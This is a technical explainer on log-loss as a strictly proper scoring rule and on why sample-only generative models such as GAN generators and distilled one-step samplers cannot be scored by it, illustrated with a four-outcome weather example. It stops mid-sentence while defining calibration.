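# Log-loss as a strictly proper scoring rule, and generative models that only give samples

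## Two ways a model can represent a distribution

A generative model is a statistical model that learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples of the same kind. The examples may be sentences, photographs, molecules or daily weather records. Large language models are generative models, and so are programs that make pictures from written descriptions.

These models differ in what a user can get from them after training. A language model gives the probability of any sentence. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which two neural networks train against each other, yields a generator that can make unlimited pictures but does not give the probability of any of them.

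This matters first for scoring. The usual score for a stated probability is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best score on average only by stating the true distribution. But computing the log-loss requires a stated probability.

### A world with four kinds of day

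Take a town where every morning is clear or cloudy and every afternoon is dry or wet, with these probabilities:

| | Dry afternoon | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear morning | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Cloudy morning | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are joint probabilities, and together they make up the distribution. All other probabilities can be calculated from them by adding and dividing. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing once another is known. After a cloudy morning the chance of rain is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6, and after a clear one it is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1. If it rained, the probability that the morning was cloudy is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

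A sealed box with a button can represent the same distribution as the table. Each press prints one day, such as "cloudy, rain", and each of the four kinds of day comes up with the probability given in the table. Producing an outcome this way is called sampling. To estimate the probability of a clear morning followed by rain, someone who has only the box must press the button many times and count. A thousand presses will give about 60 such days, give or take seven or eight. With only twenty presses, there is a 29% chance that no such day appears, which would give an estimate of zero for something that happens about 22 days a year.

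Counting how often the box prints each outcome is manageable when there are four outcomes, but not when the outcomes are photographs. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible pictures therefore has almost 30,000 digits, and nobody will ever see the box print a particular picture chosen in advance.

When a quantity varies continuously, like the afternoon's temperature, each exact value has probability zero, so we use the density, or probability per unit. If the density at 20 degrees is 0.1 per degree, the chance of a temperature between 20.0 and 20.1 is about 0.01. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) defines the likelihood as the probability that a model assigns to its training data. Suppose the data are two clear, dry days and one cloudy day with rain. Under the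 table above, their likelihood is 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.24, or about 0.070, and the average log-loss is 0.89 (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns 0.25 to every outcome has a likelihood of 0.016 and a log-loss of 1.39. Many papers also use "likelihood" for the density of a single outcome.

*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) traces the distinction between these two kinds of model to the statisticians Diggle and Gratton (1984). In their terms, a *prescribed* model comes with a formula for the log-likelihood, while an *implicit* model consists only of a random procedure that generates data. Implicit models are often the natural choice in science. As Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan point out, researchers in climate, ecology and population genetics understand the mechanisms they study well enough to simulate them directly, and they use the simulator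 as the model. Machine learning researchers now mostly say "explicit" instead of "prescribed", but they still use "implicit".

### A product of conditionals, and a function of noise

The commonest explicit model in current use is autoregressive. It splits an outcome $x$ into parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and multiplies the probability of each part given the parts before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

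In the weather world, the probability of cloud followed by rain is 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24. In a language model the parts are fragments of words, and a neural network supplies each conditional as a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Each conditional is a proper distribution, so their product is too, without further correction (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). The same conditionals can be used for sampling, by drawing the morning first and then the afternoon given that morning. Training adjusts the network's weights to give the examples in the data higher probability, which is the same as lowering the average log-loss.

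The generator of a GAN works in one go. A random number source supplies a vector of noise $z$, usually from a bell curve, and a neural network $G$ turns it into an outcome:

$$x = G(z), \qquad z \sim p(z).$$

For the weather, one random number $z$ between 0 and 1 is enough. Let $G$ print "clear, dry" when $z$ is below 0.54, "clear, rain" from there to 0.60, "cloudy, dry" from there to 0.76, and "cloudy, rain" above that. This is a complete and correct sampler. Training a generator network involves a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated examples from real ones. Meanwhile, training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator err more. This process never computes the probability of a picture.

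### Why the generator's density is out of reach

In the toy sampler, the probabilities can be worked out from how it maps noise to outcomes. "Cloudy, rain" has probability 0.24 because the stretch of noise that leads to it has length 0.24. In general, the probability of an outcome is the total probability of all the noise that $G$ maps to it, but finding that noise is difficult.

If $G$ is invertible there is no trouble, since each $x$ comes from exactly one $z$, and the density follows from the change-of-variables formula

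$$p_x(x) = p_z\big(G^{-1}(x)\big)\left|\det \frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $G$ stretches or squeezes volume around that point. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume, which lowers the density.

Most generators are not invertible. For example, if noise $z$ is drawn from the standard bell curve and $x = z^2$, then the output $x = 1$ comes from both $z = 1$ and $z = -1$, and its density is the sum of their contributions. Each contribution is the height of the bell curve at that point, 0.242, divided by the size of the slope of $z^2$ there, which is 2. The density is therefore 0.121 + 0.121 = 0.242. This calculation requires finding every input that produces the output, which is easy for $z^2$, but no practical method exists for finding every noise vector that a deep network turns into a given photograph.

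Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan write the general density as a derivative of a cumulative probability:

$$q(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_1} \cdots \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \int_{\{G(z) \le x\}} p(z)\, dz.$$

The formula adds up the probability of all the noise whose output is at or below $x$ in every coordinate, then calculates how that total changes as $x$ moves. They give three reasons why this is intractable for a deep network. The region of noise cannot be determined, the integral over it would often have no known solution even if it were known, and the derivative runs over as many dimensions as the picture has colour values.

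They describe the formula as specifying a valid density that is hard to compute, but this is wrong for the generators they care most about, which have fewer noise dimensions than output dimensions. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that when such a generator is built from standard layers, its possible outputs form a set of volume zero. With rectifier units, for instance, the network is piecewise linear, so it maps each piece of the noise space to a flat sheet in the larger output space, and these sheets together have no volume. Similarly, if a generator bends a line of noise into a circle on a page, all the probability lies on the circle, which has no area. Probability per unit of area is then undefined on the circle, so the distribution has no ordinary density.

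The noise typically has far fewer dimensions than the output. *Generative AI in Depth* (2025), a survey, notes that GANs often use a noise vector of 100 numbers. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) cites the progressive GAN, a face generator with 512 noise dimensions and about 3 million output values, and concludes that a natural image has density zero under such a generator with probability 1. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so nearly every real photograph would have infinite log-loss, however good the samples looked.

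That conclusion assumes that real images are slightly spread out in all directions, so that no picture is strictly impossible. Arjovsky and Bottou disagree, citing evidence that real data lie on a thin surface of their own. The disagreement makes little difference here, because they show that two such surfaces meet only in a negligible set unless they align perfectly. The KL divergence (the average extra log-loss from stating one distribution when the other is true) is then infinite in both directions, however close together the surfaces lie.

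One can repair the missing density by adding a little random noise to each output value. Goodfellow mentions that Gaussian noise at the last layer makes the output Gaussian given the rest of the noise, and every picture then has a positive density:

$$p(x) = \int p(z)\, \mathcal{N}\big(x;\, G(z),\, \sigma^2 I\big)\, dz.$$

This gives the model a density, but one that is hard to compute. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw many $z$ and average the integrand, but almost every $z$ yields a picture nothing like $x$ and contributes almost nothing to the average, so the estimate would need an impractically large number of draws.

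### What each family can compute

The main families of generative model fall along a scale, from exact probabilities to none.

| Family | Probability or density of a given outcome | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact | Sampling goes one part at a time |
| Normalizing flow | Exact | Every layer must be invertible |
| Variational autoencoder | A lower bound | Needs a second network to supply the bound |
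| Diffusion, flow matching | A lower bound, or a numerical integral | Hundreds of network evaluations or more |
| Energy-based | Correct up to an unknown constant | The constant is intractable, and sampling is slow |
| GAN generator | None | – |
| Distilled one-step generator | None, unless an extra output estimates it | The estimate carries its own error |

Normalizing flows are generators built to be invertible, so that the change-of-variables formula applies. The noise vector must therefore have as many dimensions as the data, and the choice of layers is restricted, since the determinant in the formula must also be quick to compute. OuYang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* that recent flows built on transformers, the architecture behind language models, often trade sampling speed against speed in computing likelihoods.

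A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a generator much like a GAN's. Arjovsky and Bottou remark that the architectures hardly differ and that the main difference is in the training. The VAE adds an encoder, a network that takes an outcome $x$ and gives a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the noise that may have produced it. With that one can compute a quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability:

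$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

In the weather world, suppose the morning is hidden and we want the probability of rain, which is 0.30 according to the table. If the encoder, given rain, assigns equal probability to clear and cloudy, the right-hand side is −1.427, which guarantees that the probability of rain is at least 0.24. If the encoder instead gives the correct conditional, 0.8 for cloudy, the right-hand side rises to −1.204, the logarithm of 0.30. The gap between the bound and the true value therefore depends on how close the encoder is to the correct conditional. In a real VAE, nobody can check that gap by adding up a table.

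Energy-based models give each outcome a score, the energy $E(x)$, and define $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum or integral of $e^{-E}$ over all outcomes. In the weather example, this is like storing the weights 27, 3, 8 and 12. The ratio 12 to 3 shows that cloud with rain is four times as probable as a clear morning with rain, but finding its probability, 0.24, requires dividing by the total, 50. Nobody can compute the corresponding total over all possible pictures.

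Diffusion models, which underlie most current image generators, are where classifications disagree. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data by many small steps of denoising. Its close relative, flow matching, learns a velocity $v(x, t)$ that carries points from noise at time 0 to data at time 1. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) files both under implicit models, next to GANs and conditional VAEs, on the ground that training does not optimize the density directly. If the question is what the finished model gives access to, they belong elsewhere. A diffusion model has a lower bound of the VAE kind, summed over its steps, and the flow version has the density itself:

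$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x_t, t)\, dt.$$

One runs the flow backwards from the picture $x_1$ to the noise $x_0$ it came from, looks up the log-density of that noise, and subtracts the divergence accumulated along the path. Divergence is the rate at which neighbouring points drift apart.

A diffusion model has a density, but evaluating it takes a lot of computation, and many users never do so. According to Ai, He and colleagues (2025) in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, an accurate value takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. Computing the divergence exactly would multiply that by roughly the number of dimensions, so practitioners estimate the divergence from random probes. OuYang and colleagues warn that this estimate is noisy, and that keeping its precision constant may take computation that grows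 with the square of the dimension.

Sampling in hundreds of steps is slow, so developers distil a trained diffusion or flow model into a student that needs only one or a few steps. Some train the student with a discriminator, as in a GAN. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that the image generators FLUX-schnell and SANA-Sprint were both trained with an adversarial distillation method. Other students learn the flow map, the function that jumps straight from one time to another. In either case the student is a function $x = G(z)$, like a GAN's generator. OuYang and colleagues note that a flow map is not guaranteed to be invertible, so it has no readily computable likelihood.

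Ai and colleagues calculated log-loss from MeanFlow, a few-step method, and compared it with that of a reference flow-matching model of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The reference had a log-loss of 3.12 bits per dimension, that is, per colour value, at 1,024 steps. MeanFlow's one-step images came close to the reference on FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (2.80 against 2.60 for the reference at 200 steps; lower is better). But the log-loss calculated from the same one-step model was −97.59. The probabilities behind that figure are meaningless, because each colour value is one of only 256 possibilities, so its probability cannot exceed one and its true log-loss cannot be negative.

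They add an output, trained alongside the sampler, that predicts the accumulated divergence. This brings the one-step MeanFlow figure to 3.51, which is at least plausible, but the four-step figure is 1.34. That is an error of 1.78 bits on each of 3,072 colour values, or about 5,500 bits per picture. OuYang and colleagues improved the training of this output and checked individual images, which is a more demanding test than checking the average. On small pictures of faces, with four steps, both their method and the earlier one matched the reference average of 1.75 exactly, but the typical error on a single image was 0.12 bits per dimension for their method and 0.24 for the earlier one. Over 12,288 colour values, even the smaller error comes to about 1,500 bits. OuYang and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantees do not cover the errors that few-step distillation introduces.

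An extra output of this kind is also a learned estimate of a log-density, and the construction doesn't force the implied probabilities to sum to one. That may be harmless for many purposes, but it is a problem for log-loss, because a model whose probabilities sum to more than one can lower its score without predicting any better.

### A density first, then log-loss

Log-loss takes a stated probability as its input, so a designer must build a model that can compute one before training on log-loss. Language models do this by chaining conditionals, and other models do it by keeping every layer invertible. GANs don't provide these probabilities, so they train against a discriminator instead. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) starts from the fact that a black-box generator's probabilities are typically unavailable, which rules out the traditional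 log-loss. A VAE has only partial access to its probabilities, so it trains by minimizing an upper bound on its true log-loss.

A model that has a computable density keeps it under adversarial training. Goodfellow observes that any invertible network of the normalizing-flow type can serve as a GAN's generator. Such a model would train on samples alone, and one could still compute the density of any picture afterwards with the change-of-variables formula. "GAN" refers to a training method, and GAN generators are sample-only because of how people usually build them.

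In the same tutorial, Goodfellow also describes the reverse case, using a cost function for the generator that, if the discriminator is optimal, amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the model, as training on log-loss does. An ordinary generator trained this way would have the same objective, in expectation, as a language model, but it would still not provide a probability for any picture.

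## Why log-loss rewards reporting true probabilities

A scoring rule is a function that takes a stated distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. Let $p$ be the stated distribution, $q$ the true one, and $S(p, y)$ the score when outcome $y$ occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score as a penalty, so lower is better. Other papers treat it as a reward. Nobody knows the outcome when the forecaster has to state $p$, so what matters is the expected score:

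$$S(p, q) = \sum_y q(y)\, S(p, y).$$

When scores are penalties, a rule is *proper* if $S(q,q) \le S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so reporting the true distribution $q$ gives the lowest possible average penalty. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $p = q$, so reporting any other distribution gives a higher average penalty.

Some rules are proper but not strictly so. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the zero-one score, which awards one point if the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurs, and nothing otherwise. In the town with four kinds of day, the chance of rain after a cloudy morning is 0.6. A forecaster who states 0.51, 0.6 or 1 scores 0.6 points on average. No forecast does better, but the forecaster has no incentive to prefer the true probability to the others that score equally well.

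### The proof

With log-loss, $S(p, y) = -\log p(y)$, and the expected score is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting $\log q(y)$ splits it into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy } H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The entropy depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is, so a forecaster can't change it. The KL divergence is the extra expected loss from stating $p$ when $q$ is true. We still need to show that this extra loss is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$.

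The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the average of some logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Apply this to the ratios $p(y)/q(y)$, weighted by $q(y)$, over the outcomes that can occur:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{q(y)>0} q(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\le\; \log\sum_{q(y)>0} p(y) \;\le\; \log 1 = 0.$$

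So the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only if the ratio $p(y)/q(y)$ is the same for every outcome with $q(y) > 0$ and $p$ puts all its probability on those outcomes. Since $p$ and $q$ both sum to one, the ratio must be one, so $p = q$. The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of sums.

After a cloudy morning, a forecaster who states the true 0.6 pays

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

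nats on average, a nat being the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms. All of this is entropy. Stating 0.9 costs 0.984 nats, and the difference of 0.311 is the KL divergence. The overconfident forecaster does pay less on rainy days (0.105 against 0.511), but pays 2.303 instead of 0.916 when it stays dry. Stating 1 costs infinity, since it stays dry on 40% of cloudy days and the forecaster has given that a probability of zero.

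### A rule that pays for exaggeration

Paying forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened is an improper rule, because a forecaster who knows the true chance does best by claiming certainty. Suppose the true chance of rain after a cloudy morning is 0.6. Someone who states a chance $r$ earns $0.6r + 0.4(1-r) = 0.4 + 0.2r$ on average. This rises with $r$, so stating 0.6 earns 0.52, while stating 1 earns 0.6.

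Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it fails for densities too. If the true distribution is the standard bell curve, reporting it scores 0.28 on average, while reporting a very narrow uniform distribution around its center scores almost 0.40. They point out that a "probability score" proposed for weather forecasts in 1999 has much the same defect. Statisticians have also used an improper rule called the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Under that criterion, forecasters do best by reporting the mean as a certainty.

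There are two classical ways to repair the linear score. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, doubles the payment and subtracts a charge for concentrating probability:

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p,y) = 2p(y) - \sum_{j} p(j)^2.$$

The expected reward is $\sum_j q(j)^2 - \sum_j (p(j)-q(j))^2$, which is greatest only when $p = q$. Subtracting the reward from one gives the more familiar penalty, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and a list with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for every other outcome.

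The spherical score divides the payment by the length of the stated list, treated as a vector:

$$S_{\text{sph}}(p,y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sqrt{\sum_j p(j)^2}}.$$

*Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains the spherical score geometrically. Its expected value is the length of the vector of true probabilities times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the forecast, so the forecaster does best by making the angle zero. Two different lists of probabilities never point in the same direction, because each sums to one, so only reporting the true probabilities makes the angle zero.

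Here are the average scores after a cloudy morning under all four rules:

| Stated chance of rain | Log-loss (penalty) | Brier (penalty) | Spherical (reward) | Linear (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (true) | 0.673 | 0.48 | 0.721 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.66 | 0.640 | 0.58 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

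There are infinitely many proper rules, and nearly all of them fit the same geometric description. For a yes-or-no event scored with rewards, the expected reward for stating a fixed chance $r$ is a straight line when plotted against the true chance $t$. The line runs from the reward for "no" at $t = 0$ to the reward for "yes" at $t = 1$, and each value of $r$ has its own line. Let $G(t)$ be the expected reward for stating the true chance. If the rule is proper, the line for $r$ touches the curve $G$ at $t = r$ and never rises above it, so the line is a tangent and the curve is convex (it bends upwards).

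The construction also runs in reverse. Draw any convex curve $G$, take the tangent at $r$, and read off its heights at the two ends:

$$S(r, \text{yes}) = G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r), \qquad S(r, \text{no}) = G(r) - r\,G'(r).$$

A rule that assigns these scores is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point, so the rule is strictly proper. The zero-one score comes from the curve $\max(t, 1-t)$, which has two straight pieces, so reports of 0.51 and 0.6 get the same score.

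For the Brier score, the curve is $t^2 + (1-t)^2$. Its tangent at 0.6 runs from 0.28 to 0.68, which are the Brier rewards for stating 0.6 when it stays dry and when it rains. The linear score has the same curve, because it gives the same average reward for stating the true probability, but its rewards for stating 0.6 are 0.4 and 0.6. The line between them meets the curve at 0.6 with the wrong slope and crosses it, so when the true probability is 0.6, a more extreme statement gets a higher average reward.

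McCarthy stated this result for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalized it using convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to general spaces of outcomes. Their version requires a regularity condition. With finitely many outcomes, this means the penalty can be infinite only if the forecaster gave the outcome that occurred a probability of zero. In each version, the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected extra penalty for misstating the probabilities. For log-loss this gap is the KL divergence, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities.

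### Only the probability of what happened

Log-loss depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. The Brier and spherical scores lack this property when there are more than two outcomes, because they also depend on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability.

With three or more outcomes, log-loss is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Suppose a rule gives the score $f(p(y))$ for some smooth function $f$. If reporting the true probabilities $q$ maximizes the expected score $\sum_y q(y) f(p(y))$ among all lists that sum to one, then shifting a little probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain. That requires $q(y)f'(q(y))$ to have the same value for every outcome. With at least three outcomes, two of them can have probabilities $x$ and $\varepsilon$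 for any $x$ between 0 and 1 and any small enough $\varepsilon$, because the remaining outcomes can make up the total. So $x f'(x)$ must be the same constant for all $x$, which means $f(x) = c\log x + d$.

The argument fails with two outcomes because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the condition only requires $x f'(x)$ to be equal at $x$ and $1-x$. The Brier penalty $(1-x)^2$ satisfies this, so the Brier score is also local for a yes-or-no event.

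"Essentially" allows for a change of scale and an added amount that depends on the outcome but not the forecast. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved the result for differentiable functions in the 1960s, and McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that this condition is unnecessary.

For densities there are more options if a rule may also use derivatives of the density at the outcome. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, found such rules with derivatives up to any even order, and proved that none exist for odd orders. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which in one dimension is the penalty

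$$S(p,y) = (\log p)''(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big((\log p)'(y)\big)^2.$$

Multiplying the density by a constant adds a constant to $\log p$, and taking the derivative removes it. The rule therefore works for an energy-based model even when nobody can compute its normalizing constant $Z$. Training on this rule is called score matching, and diffusion models grew out of this idea. The formula requires the density to meet certain conditions at the edges of its range. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula, 2026) derives strictly proper versions for bounded regions. For discrete outcomes, *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) studies similar rules that use the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes.

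Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gave to a small interval around the true value should count. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed because, if the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, they want a forecast concentrated on 20 to score better than one concentrated on 5. Log-loss gives no credit for probability placed on values near the outcome, and meteorologists often use the CRPS, a strictly proper rule based on distances.

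Locality is practical for text because computing the log-loss requires only the probability of the sequence that occurred. Computing the Brier score of a stated distribution also requires adding up the squared probabilities of all possible sequences, or estimating that sum from samples. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments (tokens), there are more than $10^{450}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens.

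### From the next token to the whole sequence

A language model provides that probability as a product of conditionals, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

In the weather example, the log-loss is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.916$ for cloud and $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$ for rain after cloud. These add up to 1.427, which is the log-loss of the whole day, $-\ln 0.24$. Training a model on next-token loss is therefore the same as training it on the log-loss of entire texts.

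The divergence splits in the same way:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the parts before $x_i$ and the average is over histories drawn from the true distribution. No term can be negative, so a misstatement at one step can't earn anything back at another. Take a model that is right about everything except rain after cloud, for which it states 0.9. It pays the extra 0.311 nats only on the 40% of days that begin cloudy. Its average loss per day rises from 1.137 to 1.262 nats.

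The total divergence is zero only if every conditional distribution is right, and then the joint distribution is right too. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel state that a rule is strictly proper exactly when a forecaster who sees $X$ before predicting $Y$ can minimize the expected score only by reporting the true conditional distribution of $Y$ for almost every $X$ that occurs. Histories that never occur have no weight in the average, so a model's predictions after them don't affect its expected loss.

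### Training language models with other scores

Splitting the task into steps also makes the Brier and spherical scores practical to compute, because the sum of squares at each step covers only the tokens in the vocabulary. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) add up the scores of the separate steps. This total is strictly proper, because a model gets the best expected total only when every conditional probability is right. It is not the same as the Brier or spherical score of the whole sequence.

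Shao and colleagues first trained models from scratch to translate from English into German and French and to summarize news articles. The models trained with log-loss learned fastest and did best on all three tasks, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. They took their training settings from earlier work with log-loss, which may have put the other scores at a disadvantage. They also suspect that log-loss gives a stronger signal early in training.

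A calculation supports that suspicion. If an untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, the slope of each score with respect to the network's raw output for the correct token is about 1 for log-loss, 0.006 for the spherical score and 0.00006 for the Brier score. This ordering matches the experimental results. The difference in slopes is probably not the whole explanation, because common training algorithms rescale them.

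Translations improved when Shao and colleagues took models already trained with log-loss and switched to another score for the last part of training. For English to German, BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. The gains were larger when they used these scores to teach LLaMA-7B, an open language model, to follow instructions. Its English-to-German BLEU rose from 25.42 to 29.15 with the Brier score, and both scores added more than 3 points on average over four translation directions. For the larger LLaMA-13B, English to German improved by less than half a point, although Chinese to English improved by more than 3.

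These gains don't show that the models stated better probabilities. Shao and colleagues found that the English-to-German model's log-loss got much worse during this extra training, while its BLEU score improved. They generated the translations with beam search, which looks for a single high-probability output, so BLEU probably depends mostly on which tokens are most probable and very little on the probabilities of the rest.

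The experiments also show that strict propriety is a limited guarantee. All three scores have the same optimum, but no real model reaches it, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data. For instance, suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 10%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score because it is closer to 1%, but its expected log-loss is infinite.

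### What "honest" means here

Gneiting and Raftery say that a strictly proper rule encourages "honest quotes". Their forecaster already holds an opinion $q$ and is deciding what to announce. She calculates her expected score under $q$, so the rule gives her no reason to announce anything other than $q$, whether or not $q$ is accurate.

When a model is trained with log-loss, the expectation is over the data, not over a belief the model already holds. Expected loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution that produced the data, including any errors. Suppose the town's weather clerk records one rainy afternoon in ten as dry. Rain then follows cloud in 54% of the records instead of 60%, and a model trained on them gets its lowest log-loss by assigning rain a probability of 0.54 on cloudy days. Assigning the real chance, 0.6, would raise its expected loss by 0.007 nats per cloudy day.

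Suppose that in some collection of documents, "the capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. The best model for log-loss gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 after those words. This is how often the word appears there in the documents, not the probability that Sydney is the capital. The probability of a sentence also depends on its length and wording, so a true sentence in unusual words can be far less probable than a common falsehood. Log-loss rewards accurate probabilities for what text comes next, and the truth of a sentence affects the score only through its effect on what people write.

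The proof is also about an expected score, while training uses an average over a finite set of examples. On the earlier data set of two clear, dry days and one cloudy day with rain, the true distribution has an average log-loss of 0.89. A model that repeats the observed frequencies, 2/3 and 1/3, gets 0.64, so it scores better than the true distribution on its own training data. With enough data and suitable conditions, the best-scoring model approaches the true distribution, but log-loss on the training examples alone can't show whether a model has learned the distribution or memorized the examples.

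A density forecast must also suit the kind of outcome being predicted. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition that asked for densities even though the quantities to predict were discrete. A density can have an arbitrarily narrow and tall spike at each possible value, so contestants had an incentive to concentrate density there and lower their log-loss without limit. The problem disappears if forecasters instead give a probability for each possible value.

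### The price of a zero

The memorizing model assigns zero probability to a cloudy, dry day. The town has one about every six days, and the first will bring an infinite penalty that no number of good forecasts can offset. This severity is defensible, because assigning zero probability to an event means treating it as impossible, and a single occurrence proves that wrong. A model trained on log-loss therefore has to leave some probability for every kind of outcome in its data, however rare. In practice, language models don't produce exact zeros, because the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities always gives positive numbers. The penalty is then finite but can still be large, such as 13.8 nats for an event given one chance in a million.

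Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Schervish that explains why log-loss is so severe. Some people carry an umbrella only if the chance of rain exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much they mind getting wet. Under mild conditions, any proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses that people with different thresholds would suffer by relying on the forecast. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log-loss weights a threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%, and the total weight is infinite.

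The same severity makes log-loss sensitive to recording errors. Suppose two forecasters cover 1,000 days in a desert. The first gives a one in a billion chance of rain every day, and the second gives one in a hundred. If it never rains, their total log-losses are practically 0 and about 10. If the records show one day of rain, the totals are 20.7 and 14.6, so the second forecaster wins. If it really rained, that ranking is right, because one in a billion was far too low. But if the record is wrong, one bad entry in a thousand has reversed the ranking. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster stays ahead, 2.00 to 2.16, whether or not the rain was real.

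The economist Selten criticized log-loss in 1998 for having no upper limit and for being highly sensitive to small changes in the stated distribution. Yu and colleagues provide some experimental support for this criticism. They found that energy-based models trained with a family of scoring rules that includes the spherical score were much more robust to contaminated data than models trained by the usual approximation to maximum likelihood.

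Bounded rules, however, give little reason to avoid stating a probability of zero. Label smoothing, a common precaution against overconfidence, provides an example. The training target keeps most of its weight on the observed token and spreads the rest evenly over the whole vocabulary. This deliberately moves the optimum away from the data. With 10% smoothing, the best probability to state for rain after cloud is 0.59 instead of 0.6. Shao and colleagues consider a case with 100 labels, one of them certain, and the same amount of smoothing. A model that ignores the smoothing and states a probability of 1 gets an infinite penalty under log-loss. Its expected reward is 0.8020 under the Brier score, against a best possible 0.8119, and 0.9010 under the spherical score, against 0.9011.

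The weak incentive also affected their translation models. A model trained with smoothed log-loss averaged 33.91 BLEU on a set of TED talks. Further training with smoothed versions of the Brier and spherical scores gave averages of 33.80 and 33.89. These rose to 34.49 and 34.43 only after Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability had fallen below the smoothed minimum.

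## From a proper loss to calibrated probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of all the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out rainy, and the same should hold for every other number the forecaster uses. Let $f(x)$ be the probability stated after seeing the evidence $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration then means that

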